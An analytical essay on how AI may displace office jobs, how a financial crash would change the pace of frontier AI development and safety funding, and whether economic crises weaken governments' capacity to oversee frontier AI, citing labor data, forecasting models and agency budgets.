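Job openings can show a fall in hiring before employment changes much. Goldman Sachs research, summarized by the Miami Herald, compared openings with their 2019 levels. The office occupations where AI can most easily substitute for people had roughly 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019, while health care, food preparation and maintenance had about 300,000 more. Across occupations, openings were 12% lower for each standard deviation increase in exposure to AI.

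This fits the payroll result, but the period since 2019 also included a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. Advertised vacancies are also becoming a worse measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling, presumably because writing an advertisement now takes almost no effort. Vacancy counts could therefore make hiring look healthier than it is.

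Employers report the same thing. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a regular collection of reports from local businesses, in which many said that even modest use of AI would let them "skip a recruiting class of entry-level workers". These anecdotes are about what firms could do and don't show how many have done it.

Surveys of workers can show whether AI has taken over parts of a job that still exists, which payroll and vacancy data can't. They are much weaker on job loss, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the employer chose software, another candidate or nobody. Many surveys ask about fears instead. Cameron reports an October survey by the financial services company TIAA in which 40% of respondents, and 51% of those in Generation Z, considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. Such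 answers help predict how people will vote, but they don't measure how many jobs have been lost to AI.

### Why a recession could release displacement suddenly

Goldman Sachs expects a slightly softer "low-hire, low-fire" job market through 2027, Cameron reports, with AI displacement having a larger effect in the years after that. But its economists warn that the full consequences of AI may not become apparent until a recession. In past recessions, they say, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply, especially after productivity booms, and didn't recover.

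Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks and, because of AI, needs only 850. Dismissing 150 people is expensive and unpleasant, so while business is good the company waits for enough clerks to leave on their own. If 10% of the original staff leave each year, it reaches 850 in eighteen months. If only 4% leave each year, because few other firms are hiring, it takes nearly four years. Suppose a recession arrives two years into this slower decline. The company has to cut costs, so it dismisses the remaining 70 surplus clerks at once, and when sales recover it has no reason to replace them.

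In a low-hire, low-fire economy, many companies could be carrying surplus workers like this, though nobody knows how many. The surplus would not appear in any of the series described above, except as part of the fall in hiring, and a recession could turn several years of gradual displacement into a few months of layoffs. In October 2025, Goldman's economists already expected most American growth to come from productivity, according to Fortune (2025). That is uncomfortably close to the conditions in which routine jobs fell hardest in the past.

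The historical pattern is an imperfect guide. Many routine jobs were in manufacturing, which suffers badly in any recession, so the sharp falls don't prove that employers had been waiting for a recession to automate. The fact that the jobs didn't come back is better evidence. Companies could also overestimate AI, cut too many people and have to hire some of them back.

A recession doesn't look imminent from the job figures. Berger expects unemployment to keep falling into at least early 2027, but thinks tighter monetary policy may slow or reverse the improvement later that year. It wouldn't matter much to the clerks whether high interest rates or a crash in AI investment caused a downturn.

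### Thresholds for the coming years

The forecasts differ so much that unemployment data should eventually show which is closer. Transformer contrasts Goldman's estimate that unemployment would rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust with the 10% to 20% unemployment that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of. In today's labor force, half a point is about 850,000 people. An increase from 4% to 10% would mean about ten million more unemployed. The United States has had unemployment above 10% for an extended period only during the Great Depression.

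Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, calls people who expect demand for office workers to collapse "the alarmed" and people who expect change over several decades "the patient". A few bad years for graduates would fit either view, so the more informative signs are whether experienced workers start doing worse and whether lost jobs come back. The cutoffs below are judgements, and no agency uses them.

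| Series | No shock | Slow squeeze | Mass displacement | How soon it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Below 4.5% | 4.5% to 6%, rising over a year or more | Up by 2 points or more within a year, and still up a year after output recovers | The rise within weeks; the failure to recover only after years |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs, compared with their peers | Gap below 10% and closing | Gap above 10% and widening, with experienced workers unaffected | Experienced workers in exposed jobs also fall behind, by 5% or more in a year | About two months |
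| Announced cuts citing AI, averaged over six months | Below 5,000 a month | 5,000 to 100,000 a month | Above 100,000 a month | Days after the month ends, sometimes years before the jobs go |
| Openings in exposed office jobs | Close to 2019 levels | Well below 2019 levels, while other openings grow | Still falling, and other openings have stopped growing | Weeks, from online advertisements |

In late 2026, unemployment is in the "no shock" column and the other three series are in "slow squeeze". We would expect this pattern if AI were closing off entry-level jobs without yet putting many people out of work, but also if the graduate job market were weak for other reasons.

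The payroll series deserves the most attention because it separates workers by age and exposure to AI, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now updates it every month. If employment of experienced accountants and programmers began to lag, the series could show it well before national unemployment changed much. Announced job cuts appear sooner but are easier to misread, so a jump in them is weak evidence of displacement unless payrolls also fall.

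A recession would make this evidence harder to interpret. Employers would blame layoffs on the economy, unemployment would rise with or without AI, and young workers would suffer as they do in any downturn. The clearest test would be whether companies rehired for jobs exposed to AI once their sales recovered. If a recession began in late 2027, the result might not be clear until 2029 or 2030, by which time the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to have automated their companies' research.

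## How a financial crash would change the speed of frontier AI

A financial crash would slow frontier AI if it slowed the growth of compute, and that depends largely on what causes the crash. AI could disappoint investors, who would then stop paying for new chips and data centers. Or AI could succeed so well that companies replace large numbers of well-paid workers, who then cut their spending and fall behind on their loans. The second kind of crash would probably hurt ordinary people more but might slow AI less, because companies in trouble could buy more AI to save on wages.

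### How much outside money the laboratories need

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Without reserves or new money from investors, it would have had to cut its spending by about half. Its revenue grew by almost 50% from the previous quarter, but its loss also grew, from $10.1 billion.

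Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, with revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Its revenue isn't quite comparable with OpenAI's, as Dina points out. When a cloud partner sells access to its models, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI in some cases counts just the part it receives. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of data its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers can cut back quickly in a recession.

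Anthropic's bigger weakness is what it has promised to spend. Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) put its compute bill at $895 billion. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026) put its annual revenue rate at $81 billion, so the bill equals about eleven years of revenue. The company can pay this only if its revenue keeps rising steeply, and quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to about 47%. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Phillips (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that shareholders would be watching whether it could stop needing constant new capital from investors and vendors. If Anthropic failed, a vendor that had invested in it would lose both its investment and a customer.

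AI laboratories rent much of their compute. A cloud company or a specialist developer builds the data center, often with borrowed money, and lenders rely on the laboratory's long-term promise to pay rent. Doubts about one laboratory's future revenue could make borrowing more expensive for builders across the country. Google is less exposed because it can pay for many chips from its advertising profits. By October 2025, the Bank of England was warning that the share prices of AI-focused companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had grown.

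### If AI disappoints investors

Investors might lose confidence because models stop improving. Progress would already be slow by then, and a crash would slow it further, probably before the alignment window had opened.

AI could also disappoint investors by becoming cheap. In Chicago Booth's article, Raghuram Rajan thinks price competition among similar models is more likely than dominance by a few platforms. With price competition, the benefits would go mostly to the firms that use AI. OpenAI's recent growth came partly from aggressive price cuts, so this outcome is at least plausible. A laboratory could go bankrupt while its models were still improving quickly, and a crash at that point could lengthen an alignment window that was already open or about to open.

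Rajan also describes how a backlash could cause the crash. If one platform gained a near monopoly while many people lost their jobs, governments would almost certainly tax or regulate away some of its profits. He asks how the company would then service its massive debts, and whether a financial crisis would follow. Lenders who expected this might withdraw their funding before any law passed.

A crash would hurt the rest of the economy mainly through falling share prices. When AI shares fall, their owners feel poorer and spend less, even if no one cancels a data center. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that stock market gains have supported demand more than AI construction has, and that they are an even more fragile base for growth than AI spending.

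### If AI succeeds and workers stop spending

The best-known version of the other crash is Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, written in February 2026 as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents let companies build their own software and shop around for everything, which ruins businesses that depended on customers not making the effort. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI that allows more layoffs. Those workers did much of the country's consumer spending, so other companies lose sales and cut staff too. Software firms default on loans that life insurers hold, and lenders start to doubt even the safest mortgages. By the end, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38%.

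AI investment keeps growing throughout. In Citrini's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its total costs fall by 14% while its AI budget quadruples. If every customer did the same and half of them then went bankrupt, AI companies would still have twice their original revenue.

Low unemployment in late 2026 doesn't refute the scenario, because claims for unemployment benefits don't surge in it until the third quarter of 2027. But the scenario has no explicit economic model, so it is hard to tell how much or how quickly AI would have to improve for any of this to happen.

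Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, supplies a model for a very similar story, as a stress test rather than a forecast. Its core is an account of how labor's share of national income changes:

change in labor's share = new tasks for people − direct replacement by AI − extra replacement by firms that are losing sales

How much AI directly replaces workers depends on how fast it improves and how widely firms have adopted it. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If new tasks appear quickly enough, labor's share holds steady or rises. If they don't, but AI improves more slowly than a threshold rate, the share settles at a lower level. Above that rate, lost sales cause so much further replacement that the share falls towards zero unless the government steps in.

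A fall in labor's share of income matters because workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners 15 cents. Labor now receives 56% of income, so consumption is about 54 cents per dollar of output (0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44). If labor's share fell to 46%, consumption would be 47 cents. Output could keep growing while consumption fell, which Chen, like Citrini, calls "Ghost GDP". But the 15 cents is a modeling assumption, and Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents. If owners spent 35 cents, consumption would fall from 63 cents to 58, a drop of 5 cents instead of 7.

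Chen adds that the damage could be worse because AI agents squeeze the profits of intermediaries such as travel sites and software vendors, and because the lost income is concentrated among the top fifth of earners, who do roughly 59% of consumer spending and have large debts. Chen estimates that a borrower whose income is one and a half times their debt payments has a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. That chance rises to 18% if the borrower's income falls by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. This would become a mortgage crisis only if the losses were lasting, hit many similar borrowers at once and were hard to fix by renegotiating loans.

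In Chen's simulations, AI that improves by 5% a year causes a slow, manageable decline in labor's share of income. At 20% a year, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over a decade, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007–2009. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with random values for all the parameters. The median result was benign, but about 14% of the runs produced a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. That 14% depends on the ranges Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis. The threshold for an explosive scenario is also inconsistent, because Chen's calibrated values put it at about 44% a year before new tasks raise it, yet Chen describes a scenario with 40% growth as explosive. The model is useful for seeing what a crisis would require, but its numbers aren't very reliable.

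### What the economists objected to

Economists and investors mostly rejected Citrini's scenario. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a senior White House economist called it "science fiction".

The main objection is that somebody has to buy what AI produces. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that AI's owners can't earn billions unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot. The income from the extra output goes to someone, who spends or invests it. The economist Brian Albrecht similarly complains in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that Citrini stops at the first step, when workers lose income, and ignores what happens as services become cheaper and people want more of them.

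Citadel Securities, a trading firm, made the same point in a report described in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The spiral would require wages to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their profits. Citadel also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more compute than companies now use. The price of compute would rise until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks, and the replacement would stop there. Expensive compute might also slow frontier research, since laboratories would give up more rental income for each chip they used for experiments.

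These are good reasons to doubt a permanent collapse in demand, but weaker reasons to doubt a temporary financial crisis. Falling prices help an unemployed analyst buy groceries, but the mortgage payment stays the same in dollars. If wages fall along with prices, debts become harder to repay. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith describes two vaguely plausible ways an AI boom could crash the economy, but he thinks neither is likely and that governments know how to respond. Chen is less confident about the response. Citing a 2026 speech by the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, Chen argues that interest rate cuts can ease credit but can't undo the displacement.

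Workers could also do badly for decades without a crash. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. A repeat could make people very angry while AI companies stayed profitable and had plenty of money for chips.

A crash of this kind would probably still slow frontier AI somewhat. Data center builders borrow from some of the lenders who would be losing money on software companies and mortgages, and those lenders might refuse to fund even sound projects. But companies with large profits could keep building, and demand for AI might be stronger than ever. The effect on compute would probably be much smaller than if investors had lost faith in AI itself.

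### How slower compute growth slows AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much AI progress depends on the growth of compute. They measure progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete, here at a 50% success rate, and call this its time horizon. Their model has two equations. The first makes time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

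Y = F(A × C)

C is the compute used in training and A is the quality of the algorithms. The second equation says how quickly algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments add to progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation because the model assumes that experiments, not people, limit progress.

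If compute for experiments grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Faster growth than that would run into ideas that are harder to find, and slower growth would leave easy ideas lying around. If training and experiments also take constant shares of a laboratory's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

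Here γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with the same algorithms. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If it remains constant, time horizon grows in proportion to compute.

The simplest case is a crash that halves the growth rate of compute, so that compute which had been quadrupling every year would only double. Time horizon has been doubling about every seven months, so it would then double about every 14 months. A sixteenfold increase, which is four doublings, would take about 56 months instead of 28.

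Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption about γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope in both. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives nearly three times the time horizon. The fit is good over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the line flattens a little at the highest levels of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

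They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would first complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer, with one-week tasks delayed by seven years rather than two. These estimates do not include a crash, which could slow compute growth earlier and by more.

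If hardware spending stopped rising but algorithms kept improving as before, a one-year window would last about eighteen months, based on Genewein and colleagues' growth factors. In Whitfill's model, the same window would last more than three years, because laboratories would have fewer new chips for experiments and algorithms would improve more slowly too.

| Hardware spending after the crash | Growth in compute | Time horizon doubles every | A one-year window becomes |
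|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising as before | 3.75-fold a year | 7 months | 1 year |
| Rises slowly enough to halve compute growth | 1.9-fold a year | 14 months | 2 years |
| Stops rising, while chips keep improving | 1.5-fold a year | 23 months | 3 years and 3 months |

### Where the model fails

The model's largest gap is that it rules out AI research speeding itself up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their forecasts to hold only until such a feedback loop begins. That loop could begin inside the alignment window, so the table above may be least reliable for the period that matters most. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or, if AI speeds up AI research, accelerate dramatically.

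An appendix to Whitfill's paper adds human researchers to the second equation. With them included, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast. The same equation allows a rough guess about AI researchers, using estimates that labor supplies about two thirds of the input to OpenAI's research and that 1% more input eventually makes algorithms about 0.95% better. Suppose a lab has a fixed stock of chips, and better algorithms let it run more or cleverer AI researchers on them. On these estimates, progress would speed up by itself only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled useful research labor. If research labor only doubled, progress would gradually slow.

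Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. If Erdil and Barnett are right that ideas are of little use without more experiments, AI would have a harder time speeding up its own development than this calculation suggests, and a crash would slow progress a fair amount. A crash would do little to slow it if cleverer AI researchers can get far more out of each experiment.

A crash also leaves existing chips and trained models intact. Suppose a laboratory uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, then loses half its customers. If it can still pay for the idle chips, it can move them to research, which would then have 50% more compute than before the crash. Bankrupt rivals would also sell their chips cheaply. The strongest laboratory's research compute could therefore keep rising for a year or more even if total compute stopped growing.

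The slowdown would take time to appear even without such a shift. Builders would probably finish nearly complete data centers, and laboratories would still learn from experiments they had already run. A crash in the last few months before the window closed might come too late to affect the models that closed it.

### What survived earlier busts

Investors and governments have lost faith in AI before. In 1973, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut its support for AI research, and American military funding shrank around the same time. Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed and companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain. During these "AI winters", which lasted for years, researchers kept working on neural networks, the method behind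 today's models, with very little money.

Both AI winters came when AI had few paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion of revenue in one quarter of 2026, so the dot-com crash is probably a better comparison. The Nasdaq stock index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the wider economy suffered little. Chen's comparison of American recessions shows consumption falling by only 0.3% in 2001. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value, but the company survived. Many of the telecom firms that had laid fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, but the cable remained and made internet traffic cheap for later companies.

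An AI crash would similarly leave behind buildings, power connections and trained models. The chips would not stay useful for as long as the cable did, because newer ones make them uneconomic within several years. The dot-com crash delayed the internet's growth without changing its direction, and the same would probably be true of AI if its customers still found it useful. But a delay of two or three years, which hardly mattered for online shopping, could be a large part of the alignment window.

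### What a crash would do to safety work

A laboratory short of money could save quickly by cutting spending on safety staff or their compute. It would also have commercial reasons to shorten safety tests. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter came to nearly $120 million a day, so its executives would find it hard to persuade creditors to accept an extra month of testing on a model that customers would pay for. Financial pressure has already led the company to reverse its position on a smaller matter, even during a boom. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising in the chatbot a "last resort", but the company began showing ads in February 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

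A longer window could make up for some of the cuts. Safety teams could keep more of their funding if they worked on problems customers already wanted solved, such as making models more reliable. But companies would have less commercial reason to fund research on whether a model is hiding bad goals.

Safety groups outside the laboratories depend heavily on donors who made their money in technology. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 closed its Future Fund, which had quickly become a large funder of AI safety work, and grantees lost money they were counting on. A fall in AI shares could cause the same problem on a larger scale. In a crash, a donor whose wealth is mostly in a laboratory's shares will probably give less just as the laboratory cuts its own safety team. Charities could reduce this risk by selling shares early and keeping a few years of spending in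 cash. A group that still had money after the crash could hire laid-off researchers and rent compute cheaply.

The risk arises mostly in a crash where AI disappoints investors. If AI succeeded but the workers it displaced stopped spending, AI shares might hold their value, leaving donors and safety teams with as much money as before. However, the needs of the unemployed would compete strongly for donors' money, and the laboratories would have less reason to slow down.

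Either crash could leave fewer companies at the frontier. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, according to Ehsan, so they would be natural buyers if it got into trouble. Fewer developers would find it easier to agree on pacing, and there would be less chance of a careless one ending the alignment window for everyone. But the buyer would get the models and chips regardless of its views on safety, and could dismiss the people who had insisted on caution.

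A government might rescue a laboratory instead, especially one that the military relied on. When the United States rescued General Motors in 2009, it took a majority stake and forced out the chief executive. It could use similar power over a laboratory to require safety tests or reserve compute for alignment research, if it still had the money and expertise during a crisis. A rescue would therefore make a slowdown easier to impose, but the government could have a financial reason not to impose one, because its shares would gain value when the laboratory grew, and it might also want the most capable models for itself.

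## Whether an economic crisis would weaken governments' ability to govern frontier AI

A rich country in an economic crisis could still afford to oversee frontier AI, because oversight costs very little by government standards. Its leaders would probably be much shorter of time, expert staff and public trust than of money. Crises have produced some of the strongest regulators in American history, but most took years to start work, and the alignment window may be shorter than that.

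### What governing frontier AI requires

Testing models requires money for staff and compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that evaluators have to do much more than run a benchmark. They have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it failed only because a question was flawed.

These evaluators must be skilled enough to notice when a company's evidence is weak, and AI laboratories pay them far more than governments do. Legislators must give somebody the power to act on a bad result, and senior officials need enough time to understand it. Public trust matters because slowing a laboratory would cost people money and might look like favoritism. IFP argues that managing the pace of AI will be impossible without an authority trusted by other governments, both political parties, industry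 and the public.

The American government struggled to govern frontier AI in 2026 even without a recession. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on its own. After its release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still didn't have access to the model.

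### The American and British testing bodies

The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the old name is still better known. The Institute for Progress puts its 2026 budget at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the whole budget would pay for about 43. The institute recommends a staff of 184.

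ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million from Congress, which it says is about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. That implies the UK institute has about $80 million, although the UK has no laboratory as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Body or proposal | Annual budget | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million | A small team of evaluators |
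| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | More rapid tests of frontier models, and studies of Chinese ones |
| "Limited" CAISI | $26 million | Basic tests and standards, with little outside contact |
| "Equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of the center |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Britain's own testing and research |
| CAISI at Britain's share of government spending | $850 million | An illustration that nobody has proposed |

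The White House prepared its 2027 request before Mythos appeared. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January that the center could benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). In June, a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law and authorize funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bipartisan draft from the same month would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. But authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately.

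The normal budget process is slow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that CAISI's parent institute was preparing its request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, during 2026. An agency that discovers a new danger just after submitting its request could wait two years for the money to deal with it, unless its managers can move funds from elsewhere.

CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to White House staff. Supporters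 think this could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

A crisis would therefore hit an institution that is already weak. This limits the harm a crisis could do to American oversight, but it also leaves little to build on in an emergency.

### Falling revenue and rising claims

The U.S. federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from personal income taxes and payroll taxes, which mostly fall on wages. Chen counts tax codes among the institutions that rely on human thinking being scarce and well paid. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, the government could lose revenue even as the economy grows.

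Suppose the government taxes labor income at 25% and capital income at 15%, rates invented to illustrate the size of the problem. With labor's share of national income at 56%, revenue is 20.6% of national income (0.25 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44). If labor's share falls to 46%, revenue falls to 19.6%. In an economy the size of America's, the difference is around $300 billion a year. Output would have to grow by about 5% to make up for it. AI might well produce that growth over several years, but not during a sudden crash.

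Spending would rise at the same time. At 10% unemployment, about ten million more people would be out of work, and paying each of them $450 a week, roughly the average American unemployment benefit, would cost about $230 billion a year. The $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI equals about three hours of those benefits, so a government wouldn't have to choose between the two.

Governments don't always base cuts on a program's value, though. In 2013, automatic federal cuts known as sequestration took about 5% from most domestic programs that Congress funds each year, whatever their merits. After 2010, the British government cut its funding for the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces, by about 35% over four years, and the agency planned a third fewer proactive inspections. By contrast, the budget of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) grew from about $900 million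 in 2008 to $1.35 billion in 2014.

One likely reason for the difference is that voters blamed the financial industry for the crisis, whereas ministers saw workplace inspections as a burden on struggling firms. If so, an AI regulator would probably gain funding in a crisis that people blamed on AI, but would be more likely to lose funding in an ordinary recession, when AI might look like the best hope of recovery.

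American states are in a worse position because nearly all of them must balance their budgets. California and New York, which have their own frontier AI laws, depend heavily on income tax from highly paid people, many of them in technology and finance. A fall in AI shares would reduce California's revenue especially sharply, since it also taxes residents' gains on shares. California, which has the most frontier laboratories, could be cutting its staff just as those laboratories came under pressure to shorten their safety tests.

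### Too little attention for AI

An economic crisis takes up the time of the few people who would have to decide what to do about a dangerous model. After 2008, Congress amended its emergency program of unemployment benefits about ten times before letting it expire at the end of 2013. Each extension took negotiation, and lawmakers were also dealing with bank rescues, a stimulus package and repeated arguments about debt.

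Governments would have good reason to put economic relief first. In Chen's simulations of rapid AI adoption, a crisis deepens roughly in proportion to the delay before the government responds. A large support program that starts within six months prevents a collapse in labor's share of income, keeping it above 40%. Later support could plausibly have to be larger. A president who spent a month on unemployment benefits instead of a report on automated research might be making the right choice, apart from its effect on the alignment window.

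Leaders in a recession would also want growth more than usual. Even without a crisis, the White House's 2027 budget proposal reflects this priority. According to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), the proposal would cut funding for cybersecurity, standards and tax enforcement and increase it for AI and quantum research. MeriTalk reports that it would cut $707 million from CISA, which already has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. Congress may reject much of this. But if AI were one of the few industries still investing, a finance minister would have a strong argument against anything that delayed a new model.

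### How financial crises change politics

The best evidence on whether crises make countries harder to govern comes from *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015), which uses the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 to compare politics before and after financial crises. It counts only crises in the banking system, with bank runs or heavy losses that led to bankruptcies, forced mergers or government rescues. To separate the effect of a banking crisis from that of lost income, it also compares recessions that involved a banking crisis with ordinary recessions and with very deep ones in which the banks survived.

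Far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties made no similar gain. Since the Second World War, governing parties have lost about 4.4 percentage points of the vote after a crisis, on average one more party has entered parliament, and the chance that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties has risen by about six points. Strikes, riots and demonstrations against the government rose from about 1.2 to nearly 3 a year.

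Weaker governments were also less stable. In the years after a crisis, a 14.5-point lower government vote share was associated with about one more major government crisis every three years. Funke and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory, and it covers only 106 observations, so it can't show that fragmentation caused the instability.

Most of these effects disappeared within ten years, but far-right support peaked only around the fifth year. An alignment window of one to three years is shorter than that, so a country hit by a banking crisis as the window opened would probably still be hard to govern when the window closed.

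Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on politics, and deep recessions without a banking crisis had far less effect than those with one. A fall in AI shares that left the banks sound, as the dot-com crash did, might therefore do little political damage. Citrini's scenario, in which software companies and homeowners default on their loans, is much closer to the crises in the study. The United States may also differ from the average country, because its two-party system makes it hard for new parties to enter Congress. Fragmentation there would more likely appear as fights within the parties and a Congress that struggles to pass laws.

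### When crises build capacity

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises make governments permanently larger. In a war or depression, the public demands action, and the government takes on new powers and staff. It gives up only some of these afterwards, because officials and beneficiaries defend the new programs and everyone else gets used to them. Higgs called this a ratchet. He disliked the result, but someone who wants stronger oversight of AI could see it as an opportunity.

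The Great Depression and the crash of 2008 fit his account fairly well. In 1933 Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits, and in 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both still exist. After 2008 it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and restricted banks' speculative trading through the Volcker rule. The start dates in the table are the stock market crash of October 1929 and the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

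| Response | Time until Congress passed the law | Time until it took practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue fund for banks, 2008 | 18 days | 6 weeks |
| Deposit insurance | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months |
| SEC | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Consumer bureau's main mortgage rules | 1 year 10 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Volcker rule | 1 year 10 months | 6 years 10 months |

All of these except the rescue fund took longer than the alignment window might last. Even if a crash stretched a one-year window to a little over three years, a crisis that began when the window opened would not produce a new regulator until after the window had closed. The timing would be better if the crisis came several years before the window opened.

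Much of the delay in the 1930s came from waiting for a president who wanted to act. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, and deposit insurance began ten months later. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed a law faster, but agencies then spent years writing the rules. AI could draft such rules in minutes, though agencies would still have to consult companies, settle disagreements with each other and defend the rules in court. Measures adopted in haste can also fail. Congress set up the National Recovery Administration in June 1933 to supervise wages, prices and competition across American industry, and the Supreme Court struck down its system of industry codes less than two years later.

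The fastest responses used institutions and powers that already existed. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an emergency lending power that Congress had given it in 1932. This is good evidence for Higgs's ratchet, because the power came from an earlier crisis and was still available in 2008. But no AI crisis has yet given governments a comparable power.

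Governments might also aim new capacity at the wrong problem. Congress gave financial regulators more power after 2008 because finance had caused the crisis. If AI caused mass unemployment, the natural response would be a larger benefits system, taxes on AI companies or limits on layoffs. Those could be good policies, but none would help an official decide whether a model was safe to use for research. IFP also worries that political pressure after AI disruption could lead to badly reasoned measures.

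Delay matters more for AI than for banking because some mistakes would be permanent. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and an economic crisis isn't one of them. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, all technical, such as continued improvements in algorithms or the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. Even if a company deleted such a model, nobody could prove that no copies remained. He thinks governments could reverse three of the five political problems on his list, including the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections.

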